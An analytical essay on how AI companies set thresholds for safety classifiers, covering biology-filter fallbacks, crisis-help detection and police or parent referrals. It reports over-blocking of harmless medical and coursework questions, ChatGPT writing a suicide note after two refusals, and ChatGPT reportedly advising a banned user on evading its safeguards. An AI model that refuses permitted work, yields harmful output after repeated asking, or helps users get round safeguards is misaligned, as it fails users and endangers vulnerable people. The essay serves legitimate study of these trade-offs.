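On August 7, Anthropic announced that a retrained classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Users could now expect far fewer fallbacks when they asked about lab results, symptoms or coursework.

Anthropic could have achieved the same reduction by raising the old classifier's threshold, but this would probably have let through more of the dangerous requests. The figures below are invented and assume 10,000 biology requests, ten of them dangerous.

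| Classifier | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, low threshold | 8,000 | 1 |
| Original, higher threshold | 1,200 | 4 |
| Retrained | 1,200 | 1 |
| Retrained, slightly lower threshold | 2,000 | 0 |

Changing a threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, because the scores stay the same. If retraining produces a classifier whose scores separate harmless requests from dangerous ones more clearly, the company can reduce both errors, as in the last row.

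The written rules matter because Anthropic generates training examples from them. If the rules describe forbidden work in detail but hardly mention lab results, the training data will contain few harmless examples with medical vocabulary, and the classifier may learn to treat that vocabulary as a sign of danger. A detailed rule that allows questions about lab results produces the missing examples. The classifier then gives these questions lower scores, while dangerous requests can keep their high scores.

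Anthropic had already reduced both false alarms and missed attacks once, in the forerunners of Fable 5's classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described a prototype that guarded against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An improved version refused about 1.74%, and a smaller share of a sample of recorded attacks succeeded against it. The team had greatly expanded the rules on harmless content, but it had also recalibrated the thresholds and added more varied training examples, so the improvement can't be attributed to the rules alone. The attackers had also designed their attacks for the prototype, and might have succeeded more often if they had been able to target the improved version.

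For another version, limited to chemical weapons, the team chose the thresholds that caught the most test attacks while keeping false positives below fixed limits. One limit was 5% of single-message requests in a public collection of chats. This version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic notes in its summary that the increase was not statistically significant.

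The successor, from January 2026, had a rate of 0.05%, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls an 87% drop. The improvement is probably real, but 87% is too exact because the two figures measure slightly different things. The earlier figure was an increase of 0.38 percentage points over a model without classifiers, while the 0.05% was the share of all traffic that the new system flagged. Cunningham and colleagues measured the newer rate in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the results.

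Five months later, Fable 5 launched with most of biology blocked. Anthropic had deliberately widened the range of requests it wanted to stop, so the extra blocking doesn't mean the technology had got worse. Policy changes are also a reason for caution about the 85%. When a company rewrites its rules, it may reclassify some requests as harmless, and fewer requests then trigger fallbacks even if the classifier is no better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones.

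### The missing miss rate and the case for an early release

Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm. It did not publish the threshold, a miss rate for either classifier, or the share of harmless biology requests that the new classifier still blocks.

Without a miss rate, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the 85% cut in fallbacks came with more misses. In the invented example, raising the old threshold and retraining both cut fallbacks by 85%, but one missed four dangerous requests and the other missed one. Anthropic may have good reason to keep the threshold secret, but a miss rate on a private set of test requests would be of little use to attackers. The company has published such figures before, reporting in 2025 that its chemical weapons classifiers and the model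 together refused over 95% of test attacks. Outsiders can also count both kinds of error. *BioTIER* (2026) recorded which biology prompts earlier Claude models wrongly accepted and which they wrongly refused.

Anthropic argues that it could have avoided the false alarms only by holding the model back for "weeks or months". The dates partly support this. If the company had waited for the August classifier, people who wanted Fable 5 for programming or writing would have lost about 40 days of use, not counting the suspension. People with health questions got Opus 4.8 in the meantime, as they would have during a delay.

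Some critics object to the restrictions themselves, so an earlier release doesn't address their objection. In a post that Reece (2026) reproduced, the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo called it "deeply wrong" to restrict harmless work with filters so sensitive that they often blocked medical questions. He added that Anthropic had benefited from open research. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such abilities slows scientific progress. He was responding to the limits on AI research, but his point applies at least as well to biology, where professionals still could not rely on Fable 5 after the August update unless Anthropic gave them special access.

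If Fable 5 can help someone build a biological weapon, some loss to science is worth accepting, and Anthropic's argument for a broad filter is reasonable. The argument is less convincing as a defence of the specific filter it released. "What is protein?" was getting a normal answer within days, so at least some false alarms apparently did not take months to fix. Testing the filter on a few hundred questions from school textbooks and medical exams would probably have revealed the problem before launch.

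### Rewording, switching and leaving

Anthropic's advice to edit a blocked message and retry seldom helped with the rare-disease questions. When Okonkwo and colleagues repeated the 1,115 refused questions in plainer wording, Fable 5 answered only 104 of them (9.3%). Harmless users who keep rewording blocked requests also make attackers harder to find. If 300 harmless users and three attackers retry on the same day, only about 1% of the people retrying are attackers. A more precise classifier would block fewer harmless users, so repeated attempts would be a much better warning sign.

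A false alarm can also affect more than one answer. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the flagged request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and Claude's memory of earlier chats, so users may not be able to tell what triggered the fallback. Anthropic should therefore include the disruption to the rest of the conversation in *c*.

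Fallbacks may also become rarer because some users choose Opus for anything related to biology to avoid being rerouted. This would not affect Anthropic's 85% figure if its testing ran both classifiers on the same requests, but it would affect a comparison of live traffic before and after the update.

Complaints don't show how many people left, and the reports about Google's Gemini are too weak a basis for saying that stricter filters drove users away. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) claims that an update in late August made the app refuse harmless creative writing, and that its rating in Google's app store then fell from 4.66 to 3.86. The complaints may be genuine, but the site is anonymous and relies on app reviews and forum posts, and the article dates one of its main sources to the day after its own publication.

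Individual users describe moving between services. In the forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, one user had turned to Gemini when GPT seemed to be getting worse, and complained that aggressive filters had now ruined Gemini too.

According to Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support*, the software developer Jack Darcy found that an earlier update to Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to override the filter settings developers had chosen, which stopped some apps for trauma survivors from working properly. The survivors could not change the filters, and many may not have known that their app used Gemini. A company that sells its model to other businesses may therefore never hear from the people its false alarms harm most.

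### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic charges for requests that Fable 5's classifiers for biology, distillation or AI development block before the model responds. The company says charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its false positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026, though it doesn't give the rates. Blocks in other categories, such as cybersecurity, are free if they come before any output. When a block comes partway through an answer, the user pays for the request and the text produced so far. An Opus answer after a fallback costs extra, although Anthropic gives a credit towards processing the conversation again.

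The charge for a blocked request is usually small. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a 1,000-token question costs one cent, and one with 100,000 tokens of attached documents costs a dollar. An attacker who made 100,000 short attempts would pay about $1,000. That might discourage a hobbyist, but not the well-resourced groups that Anthropic says it worries about most.

Being charged for a refusal may irritate an honest user out of proportion to the amount. The charge increases *c*, which is a reason under the cost rule to set a slightly higher threshold. The charge is easier to justify if the company publishes its false positive rate and refunds users when a reviewer finds that the block was a mistake.

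## Setting the threshold for offering crisis help in a conversation

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* puts this at over 1.35 million people, if ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of the other users would offer crisis help to about 18 million more people.

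The base rate depends on what the classifier scores. OpenAI found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages. With 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate, a classifier that scored each user's week would have a precision of about 6.7%, and one that scored each message would have about 2.3%. OpenAI's weekly estimate of 0.15% of users is uncertain. If its detection wrongly counted 0.05% of users, a third of the people in the estimate would not belong there. The company warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

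### What companies have published about detection

OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, but it gives no figure for either. It does report that an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm scored the updated GPT-5's replies as 91% compliant with the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. Two months earlier, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT had shown some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated the severity. It said it was adjusting the thresholds but did not say how many more false alarms would result.

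Anthropic says in its help page *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* that it would rather offer support that isn't needed than miss someone who could use it. According to Anthropic's published crisis protocol, the detection system also covers users who want to help someone else. The protocol says that Anthropic regularly evaluates the system, but it includes no error rates.

Like OpenAI's, Anthropic's published figures describe the chatbot's replies. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk and refused 0.075% of harmless ones. In longer conversations, the model responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios.

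In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. Clinicians reviewed a random 600 of these conversations and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The language model used for the audit had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations, so its precision was 54.5%. With only six real cases, its true recall could be as low as 54%.

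The base rate among Ash's users was about 1%. With the same error rates, the model would raise 1,000 true alarms and about 8,400 false ones in the hypothetical chatbot service, where the base rate is 0.1%. Its precision would fall to about 11%.

Ash also has a live classifier, which failed to flag 80 conversations that clinicians confirmed as involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm. One user had a private code of shapes and colours for these subjects, and the classifier didn't flag messages written only in that code. But the chatbot itself gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations. The benefit of a classifier, *B*, should therefore include only the help that the chatbot would not have offered. A service with a capable chatbot can set a higher threshold for its banner than one with a poor chatbot.

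### From a change of tone to an ended chat

The cost rule gives a different cut-off for each response. The costs and benefits below are invented. *B* is the average benefit across everyone in crisis who gets the response, including those who ignore it. If a call to a helpline is worth 1,000 units and 5% of people in crisis call because they saw the panel, the panel's *B* is 50.

| Response | Loss from a false alarm (*c*) | Benefit in a real crisis (*B*) | Cut-off |
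|---|---|---|---|
| More careful tone | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2% |
| Direct question about suicide | 0.2 | 40 | 0.5% |
| Helpline panel | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Switch to another model | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Ended chat | 50 | Possibly below zero | Possibly none |

The milder responses have lower cut-offs because they disturb harmless users much less, while their benefit to someone in crisis falls by less or not at all. A harmless user may not notice a more careful tone, and can answer a question in one word. A panel interrupts the conversation, and switching models takes away the one the user chose.

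Ending the chat is different because it can also hurt the person in crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) argue in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that cutting off a conversation may itself be harmful, since it can amount to abandoning someone at the worst moment. According to their comparison of company policies in early 2026, Google's Gemini redirected users to crisis resources and did not continue the conversation when a prompt seemed very likely to concern suicide or self-harm. If ending a chat does people in crisis more harm than good, no threshold can justify it, however accurate the classifier is.

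### Do helpline messages annoy, distress or silence people?

In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, an anonymous user complains that hotline prompts appear even when a conversation is clearly autobiographical, and that they increase the user's distress and anger. The user asks for a way to turn them off. We can't tell from one post how common this reaction is.

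*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent found the repeated advice frustrating and went to sleep. However, 60% took some other constructive step, such as using a coping technique, talking to someone they knew or seeking professional care.

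The survey is weak evidence about the people at greatest risk, because only four respondents had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal. Most respondents were satisfied with the chatbot's help, but people who had a bad experience may have been less likely to take part.

There is even less evidence that helpline messages stop people from talking. In *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) worry that a teenager who opens up for the first time may find a templated referral invalidating and be less willing to seek help again. This is plausible, but it is an argument from an opinion paper rather than a finding. Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, supported the work.

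Search engines have shown helpline notices for much longer than chatbots have. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) analysed searches in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Google showed notices in all four places, while Bing showed them only in the United States and Britain. Later searches about suicide did not differ significantly between places with and without notices. Cheng and Yom-Tov conclude that the notices are not associated with harm and that any benefit to search behaviour is small. But they could not see whether anyone phoned the number, and a box above search results is less intrusive than an interruption in an intimate conversation.

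Even people who visit a helpline's website often don't contact the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,800 people a month take an anonymous self-test on the Dutch helpline's site. About 70% score high for suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go to the page about contacting the helpline. The way help is presented may affect whether people use it. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* reports that many people who searched for suicide-related terms engaged with an advertisement below the usual hotline banner, and that many called the national hotline from the page it linked to.

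The studies suggest that a single helpline panel does little harm but that few people act on it. Lower uptake raises the threshold. If 5% of people in crisis call after the first panel but only 1% would call after the tenth, *B* falls from 50 to 10 and the cut-off rises from 2% to 9%. Neither Ajmani and colleagues nor Cheng and Yom-Tov measured how the response changes with repetition, so a company would have to test this itself.

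Users can dismiss Anthropic's banner, and after it appears, a timer blocks it for about two hours. A novelist who works on a suicide scene for three hours will therefore see it at most twice. But someone might trigger the banner with a vague remark and describe a suicide plan an hour later, when the timer still blocks it, so an explicit plan should override the timer.

### When the user refuses help

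Chatbots also repeat referrals in their own replies. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested this in September 2026 in 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts and declined outside help, then refused again each time the chatbot still recommended it, up to ten refusals in total. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

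All 17 chatbots recommended help at first, and in 99.7% of cases they did so in their first reply. After that, their behavior varied widely.

| Chatbot | Average refusals before it stopped recommending help (maximum 10) | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Conversations in which it recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.94 | 2.0% | 99.3% |
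| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.17 | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.01 | 100% | 76.0% |

Gemini kept repeating the referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude almost always dropped the referral after one refusal but kept asking about safety. Gemini would score far above Claude on a test that counted only referrals, and far below it on one that counted only questions about safety. Nepal and colleagues think it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be.

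The cost rule suggests that chatbots should persist more when the danger is greater. They persisted only slightly more, continuing through an average of 4.3 refusals when the user stated an intent to die and 3.0 when the user had only wished to be dead. Only 2.0% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Saltz and Leibowicz mention that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will. A chatbot that learned a user had this fear could suggest a friend or a doctor instead of repeating the helpline number.

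The simulated user could not become annoyed, feel abandoned or change their mind, so the test can't show which approach works best. The test also accessed the models directly, without the banners and other safeguards that consumer apps may add.

### ChatGPT's switch to other models

In September 2025, OpenAI said it was beginning to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models like GPT-5-thinking. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company said it did this because these models applied safety guidelines more consistently. By late October, OpenAI had also rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

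By clinicians' ratings, the new GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than the older GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. This gives some idea of the benefit, which could be large for someone in crisis.

The loss to a harmless user is harder to estimate. A user who has confided in one model for months may notice when another takes over, and may feel that the company is punishing them for being sad. Kaveladze and colleagues describe a similar problem for a young person whose chatbot has long played a zany alien friend. A sudden switch to an authoritative helper may be jarring, but an alien character would be just as inappropriate in a crisis. The October announcement doesn't say how many harmless conversations OpenAI rerouted or how users reacted, so nobody outside the company can judge whether its threshold for switching was too low.

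*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later change that relies more on context, using safety summaries to carry short notes about earlier warning signs into later chats. In difficult tests involving suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's updates improved safe responses by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the first figure could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave either 40% or 10% of responses unsafe.

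The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and an inaccurate summary could carry one false alarm into several later conversations. OpenAI reduces this risk by keeping the summaries only for a limited time.

### Crises that chatbots still miss

Complaints about too many warnings could persuade a company to raise its threshold, but recent tests found serious failures to respond. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a study in which 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care, fell short when users showed suicidal behaviour.

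The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly, but most still helped too readily with tasks such as writing farewell notes, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

NPR investigated a death that involved a similar failure. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, died by suicide in February 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT, which she had told to act as a therapist. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, it advised her to seek professional help and referred her to 988, the US crisis line. Her mother, Laura Reiley, says that ChatGPT never assessed how likely she was to attempt suicide. It twice refused to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one the third time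 she asked.

ChatGPT would have succeeded by the usual measures when it detected suicidal thoughts in Reiley's daughter and gave her a helpline number. A lower threshold for showing the number would have changed little. She needed a system that still took the danger into account when she made a later request. Reiley also believes that without the chatbot, her daughter might have confided in other people. One case can't establish that, but it is a reason to count a chatbot's effect on a user's other relationships among the possible harms of a poor response.

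OpenAI told NPR that it has since strengthened ChatGPT's responses. But in all five pairs of versions that Nepal and colleagues compared, the newer one was quicker to stop recommending outside help.

### The legal duty to refer users

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested already did this almost every time. They differed most in what they did after the user refused the referral, and Nepal and colleagues write that current laws do not specify what a chatbot should do then.

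A legal duty to refer users to crisis help encourages companies to set low thresholds, because a company could break the law by missing a user at risk but not by raising a false alarm. A company could satisfy such a duty by showing a helpline to nearly everyone. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists legal requirements that are contradictory or unsupported by evidence as one of the problems companies face.

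Regulators could balance the incentive by requiring companies to publish precision alongside an estimate of recall. A count of referrals would not be enough, since false alarms would raise it too.

### Asking before showing a helpline

Asking users directly about suicide can reduce both false alarms and missed cases. Suicide prevention programmes teach laypeople, such as teachers and religious leaders, to ask directly, and Kaveladze and colleagues recommend that chatbots do the same and respond in proportion to the answer.

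At setting B, the high threshold, 800 of the hypothetical service's 1,799 flags are real crises. That share is well above the 2% cut-off for showing a helpline panel, so the service shows one to every flagged user immediately. Setting A, the low threshold, flags another 150 crises and 18,981 harmless conversations. These additional conversations have an average 0.8% chance of being a crisis, which is too low for a panel but above the 0.5% cut-off for a question, so the chatbot asks these users whether they are thinking about suicide.

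Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of people in crisis say yes, 20% give no clear answer and 10% say no. Among people not in crisis, 1% say yes, perhaps as a joke or while playing a character, 4% give no clear answer and 95% say no.

| Answer | In crisis | Not in crisis | Chance of a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 105 | 190 | 36% |
| No clear answer | 30 | 759 | 4% |
| No | 15 | 18,032 | 0.1% |

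The first two groups are now above the cut-off for a panel. If the service shows the panel to them and to everyone flagged at setting B, it reaches 935 people in crisis and 1,948 others, a precision of 32%. Showing it to everyone flagged at setting A would reach only 15 more people in crisis but about 18,000 more who don't need it. The drawback of the first approach is that the chatbot asks nearly 19,000 users who aren't in crisis an unexpected question.

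The result for unclear answers depends on how many harmless users ignore the question. If 10% did so instead of 4%, the chance of a crisis among users with unclear answers would drop to 1.6%, and the service should ask again more gently instead of showing the panel.

People in crisis may also say no because they are ashamed or afraid of what will happen next. Even if half of the people in crisis who were asked said no, the panel would still reach 875 people in crisis, compared with 800 at setting B alone. The service should show the panel to users flagged at setting B without asking them first, because some would say no and miss the help.

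## Setting the threshold for alerting parents, trusted contacts or police

When a chatbot shows a helpline panel, only the user sees it. An alert to a parent, a friend or the police reveals something the user may have told nobody else, and the company can't take it back. The harm from a false alarm (*c*) and the benefit of a correct alert (*B*) both depend on who receives it, so each type of recipient needs a separate cut-off. Police referrals need more than one cut-off, because the benefit also depends on how serious the threatened harm is.

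The figures below are invented.

| Recipient and danger | *c* | *B* | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted contact, risk of suicide | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| Parent, risk of suicide | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Police, threat to assault one person | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| Police, plan for a mass shooting | 200 | 20,000 | 1% |

A false alarm to a trusted contact does less harm because the user picked that person in advance. Teenagers don't choose their parents, and an alert may put a girl in danger if she has told ChatGPT that she is gay or that her father hits her. OpenAI reduces this risk by giving parents only the information they need to keep the teenager safe. Police can stop attacks that relatives can't, but a mistaken visit may end in an arrest or worse.

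The 1% cut-off for a mass shooting assumes that police act on every referral. If police instead respond in proportion to the share of referrals that are real, as most students did in the cockpit experiment, and that share is half, the response-dependent formula gives a cut-off of about 26%. But police might well respond to nearly every referral about a possible school shooting, as nurses do to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, and 1% would then be closer to the right figure. AI companies have not published how police respond to their referrals, so they cannot show which cut-off is more realistic.

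### From automated flag to police referral

OpenAI described its process in April 2026. Classifiers and other automated tools flag an account or a conversation. Trained reviewers then examine the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate the case for a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it concludes that there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It tells no one except the user about most bans for violence.

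Each of these decisions has its own threshold, and a case has to pass all of them before OpenAI contacts the police. Suppose the automated tools flag 90% of users who are planning violence, reviewers escalate 90% of those, and investigators refer half of the cases that reach them to the police. OpenAI would then refer about 40% of the dangerous users. Tools that flagged all of these users would raise that only to 45%, but referring 80% of the investigated cases with the original tools would raise it to 65%.

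The early thresholds can be low because a false flag takes up a reviewer's time and intrudes on the user's privacy but does not send police to anyone's home. Reviewer capacity limits how low they can go. The last threshold has to be higher, partly because errors there are hard to undo. Users can appeal a ban, but someone OpenAI has reported to the police may not find out until officers arrive.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

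On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the town's secondary school, and then killed herself (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that 27 people were injured.

About eight months earlier, in June 2025, the shooter had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, human reviewers read it, and the company banned it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed telling the police, but management decided against it. In a letter to Canada's AI minister after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that staff had not found "credible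 and imminent planning", the company's standard for a police referral.

OpenAI had already found the first account and taken it seriously enough to ban it, so a lower classifier threshold would have flagged other accounts without helping here. The case stopped at the last decision, where the standard required a credible and imminent danger. An attack eight months away may not be imminent in any ordinary sense, so the staff could have applied the standard correctly and still reached a disastrous result.

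Detection did fail later: OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary acknowledged that the company discovered the shooter's second account only after her name became public. According to a Mother Jones article summarised in The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying'* (2026), ChatGPT advised her on getting around its safeguards while she was using this account. Mother Jones did not disclose its sources. The second account also shows a weakness of banning someone without a referral to police. After the ban, the company lost track of her while she kept using ChatGPT, whereas a police file would have remained available to officers whatever she did online.

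OpenAI has since loosened its standard and no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it refers the case. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. Her letter of February 26 said that work on the new criteria took place "several months" earlier, which was probably before the shooting. If the looser standard was already in force by then, nobody seems to have applied it to the old account. A company that lowers its referral threshold should therefore review recently banned accounts that fell just short of the old one.

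The exact wording of such a standard affects which plans qualify. The statement that The Standard quotes refers to a "credible or imminent" plan, while O'Leary's letter has "credible and imminent". A believable plan for an unknown date qualifies only under the "or" wording. According to the Mother Jones article, the shooter had also asked about an attack on a real shopping mall, so she may have named a target, though not the one she attacked. Reviewers need written examples of borderline cases as well as the standard's wording, or two of them will apply different thresholds without noticing.

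### Why one miss cannot set the threshold

We can't conclude from eight deaths alone that OpenAI's threshold was too high, although it may have been, because any threshold that lets some cases go unreported will eventually miss someone. To judge the threshold, we would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI did not report and what their owners went on to do.

Suppose staff had closed 1,000 accounts that looked much like this one. If one of the 1,000 owners later attacked someone, the risk per account was 0.1%, and reporting them all would have sent police after 999 people who would not have attacked anyone. If 20 owners did, the risk was 2%. Under the invented 1% cut-off for a mass shooting, OpenAI should have reported all of the accounts in the second case and none in the first, but the Tumbler Ridge shooting is compatible with both cases.

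It is also uncertain what a referral would have achieved. Police might have found weapons, or they might have closed the file after the young woman told them she was writing fiction. The less likely a warning in June was to prevent the attack, the smaller *B* is.

The courts may produce some of the missing evidence. Survivors sued OpenAI in September, alleging a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuits and argues that conversations with AI deserve the same free speech protection as books. It is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports. On December 5, a California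 judge ordered the release of the shooter's conversations, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The release will let readers judge whether the staff misread the danger, but it won't show them the similar accounts that didn't lead to violence, which matter just as much in setting the threshold.

These lawsuits penalize misses more than false alarms, as does the legal duty to refer suicidal users. Someone who lost a job after a mistaken police visit may never find out why the police came, and so may never sue.

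### Referrals without a denominator

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries they went to, how many led to charges, how many conversations they came from or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

Two hundred referrals among 900 million weekly users is about one for every 4.5 million people. We can't judge from that rate whether the threshold is too high or too low without knowing how many users were seriously planning violence. If 900 were that quarter, OpenAI reported at most 22% of them. If only 90 were, at least 55% of its referrals were wrong.

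OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, and some individual cases support this. Park (2026) reports in the Korean outlet iNews24 that a Florida man told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she went and planned to wait for her in a car park. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to local police. The man pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, though his lawyer said he owned no guns.

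A case in Brazil is harder to classify. OpenAI reported a farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. Rijo writes that the authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI supplied only the farmer's side of the conversation. If so, investigators could not tell whether he had proposed a plan or was answering a chatbot's questions about a story. A referral should include enough of the chatbot's replies for the police to judge the context.

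Cases like these become public because something happened. Referrals that lead only to an awkward conversation at someone's door rarely make the news, so we could learn little about precision from even a long list of successes.

### Two referrals by Anthropic

Anthropic has reported at least two users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), describes both cases, relying on news reports that drew on police records. In August 2026, a man in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. He later said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. In the other case, a Florida woman wrote that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Automated monitoring flagged the messages, reviewers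 read them, and Anthropic contacted the police. Deputies arrested her, and she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. She faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026).

It would be hard to blame a reviewer for reporting either message, but the two cases show how difficult it is to label a referral afterwards. People who made a serious threat have good reason to call it a joke, so the explanations don't prove that the alarms were false. The arrest doesn't prove that the alarm was right either, because where writing a threat is itself a crime, an arrest confirms only that someone wrote it, not that they would have carried it out. A company that counts arrests as correct alarms will overestimate its precision.

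A company that uses imminent danger as its standard for referrals needs reviewers who work weekends. The San Francisco man sent his messages on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. If he had meant to attack that weekend, the referral would have come too late to help anyone, yet it would still have counted as a true alarm.

### Parents and ended chats

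Since July 2026, OpenAI has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for violating its rules on violence, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. These notices are in addition to the alerts about acute distress. They may arrive only after the most serious conversations are over, but OpenAI presumably sets a high bar for deactivating an account, which should keep false alarms rare.

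OpenAI is also working on notices for a milder trigger. Constantin reports that the company would notify parents when it pauses a teenager's account because ChatGPT has ended several chats over a fixation on violence. Suppose OpenAI sends 100 notices about deactivated accounts, of which 80 reflect a real danger, and 400 about paused accounts, of which 100 do. Adding the second kind lowers overall precision from 80% to 36%. Parents who can't tell the two kinds apart may start to treat both as overreactions, so each notice should state plainly what happened and how sure the company is.

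Ending a chat may prevent ChatGPT from feeding an obsession, but it also makes police referrals harder to judge, because the user can no longer reveal whether there is a date, a weapon or a victim. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not published how many chats it has ended. If a reviewer doesn't read an ended chat soon afterwards, the company may have lost its best chance to judge the danger.

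### What schools learned from Gaggle

American schools have sent this kind of alert for years. The company Gaggle uses software to scan pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other dangers, and passes worrying material to school officials. In 2025, the Associated Press obtained figures for the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, through a public records request. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, and more than 200 came from homework.

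Precision of just over a third is much better than that of most hospital alarms. A school can also check an alert more easily than a chatbot company can, because a counsellor may already know the pupil and can ask them directly. If a false alarm led only to a short talk, this precision would be acceptable.

The harm from an alert depends largely on what the recipient does next. The Associated Press also described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who made an offensive joke about killing people in a chat with classmates. After the software flagged it, police arrested her, and she was strip-searched and held overnight in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, or about one for every seven alerts. Those examinations may have saved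 some children's lives and frightened others who needed a different kind of help. A company can't calculate *c* for an alert without knowing how schools, parents or police will react, and it has little control over how they react.

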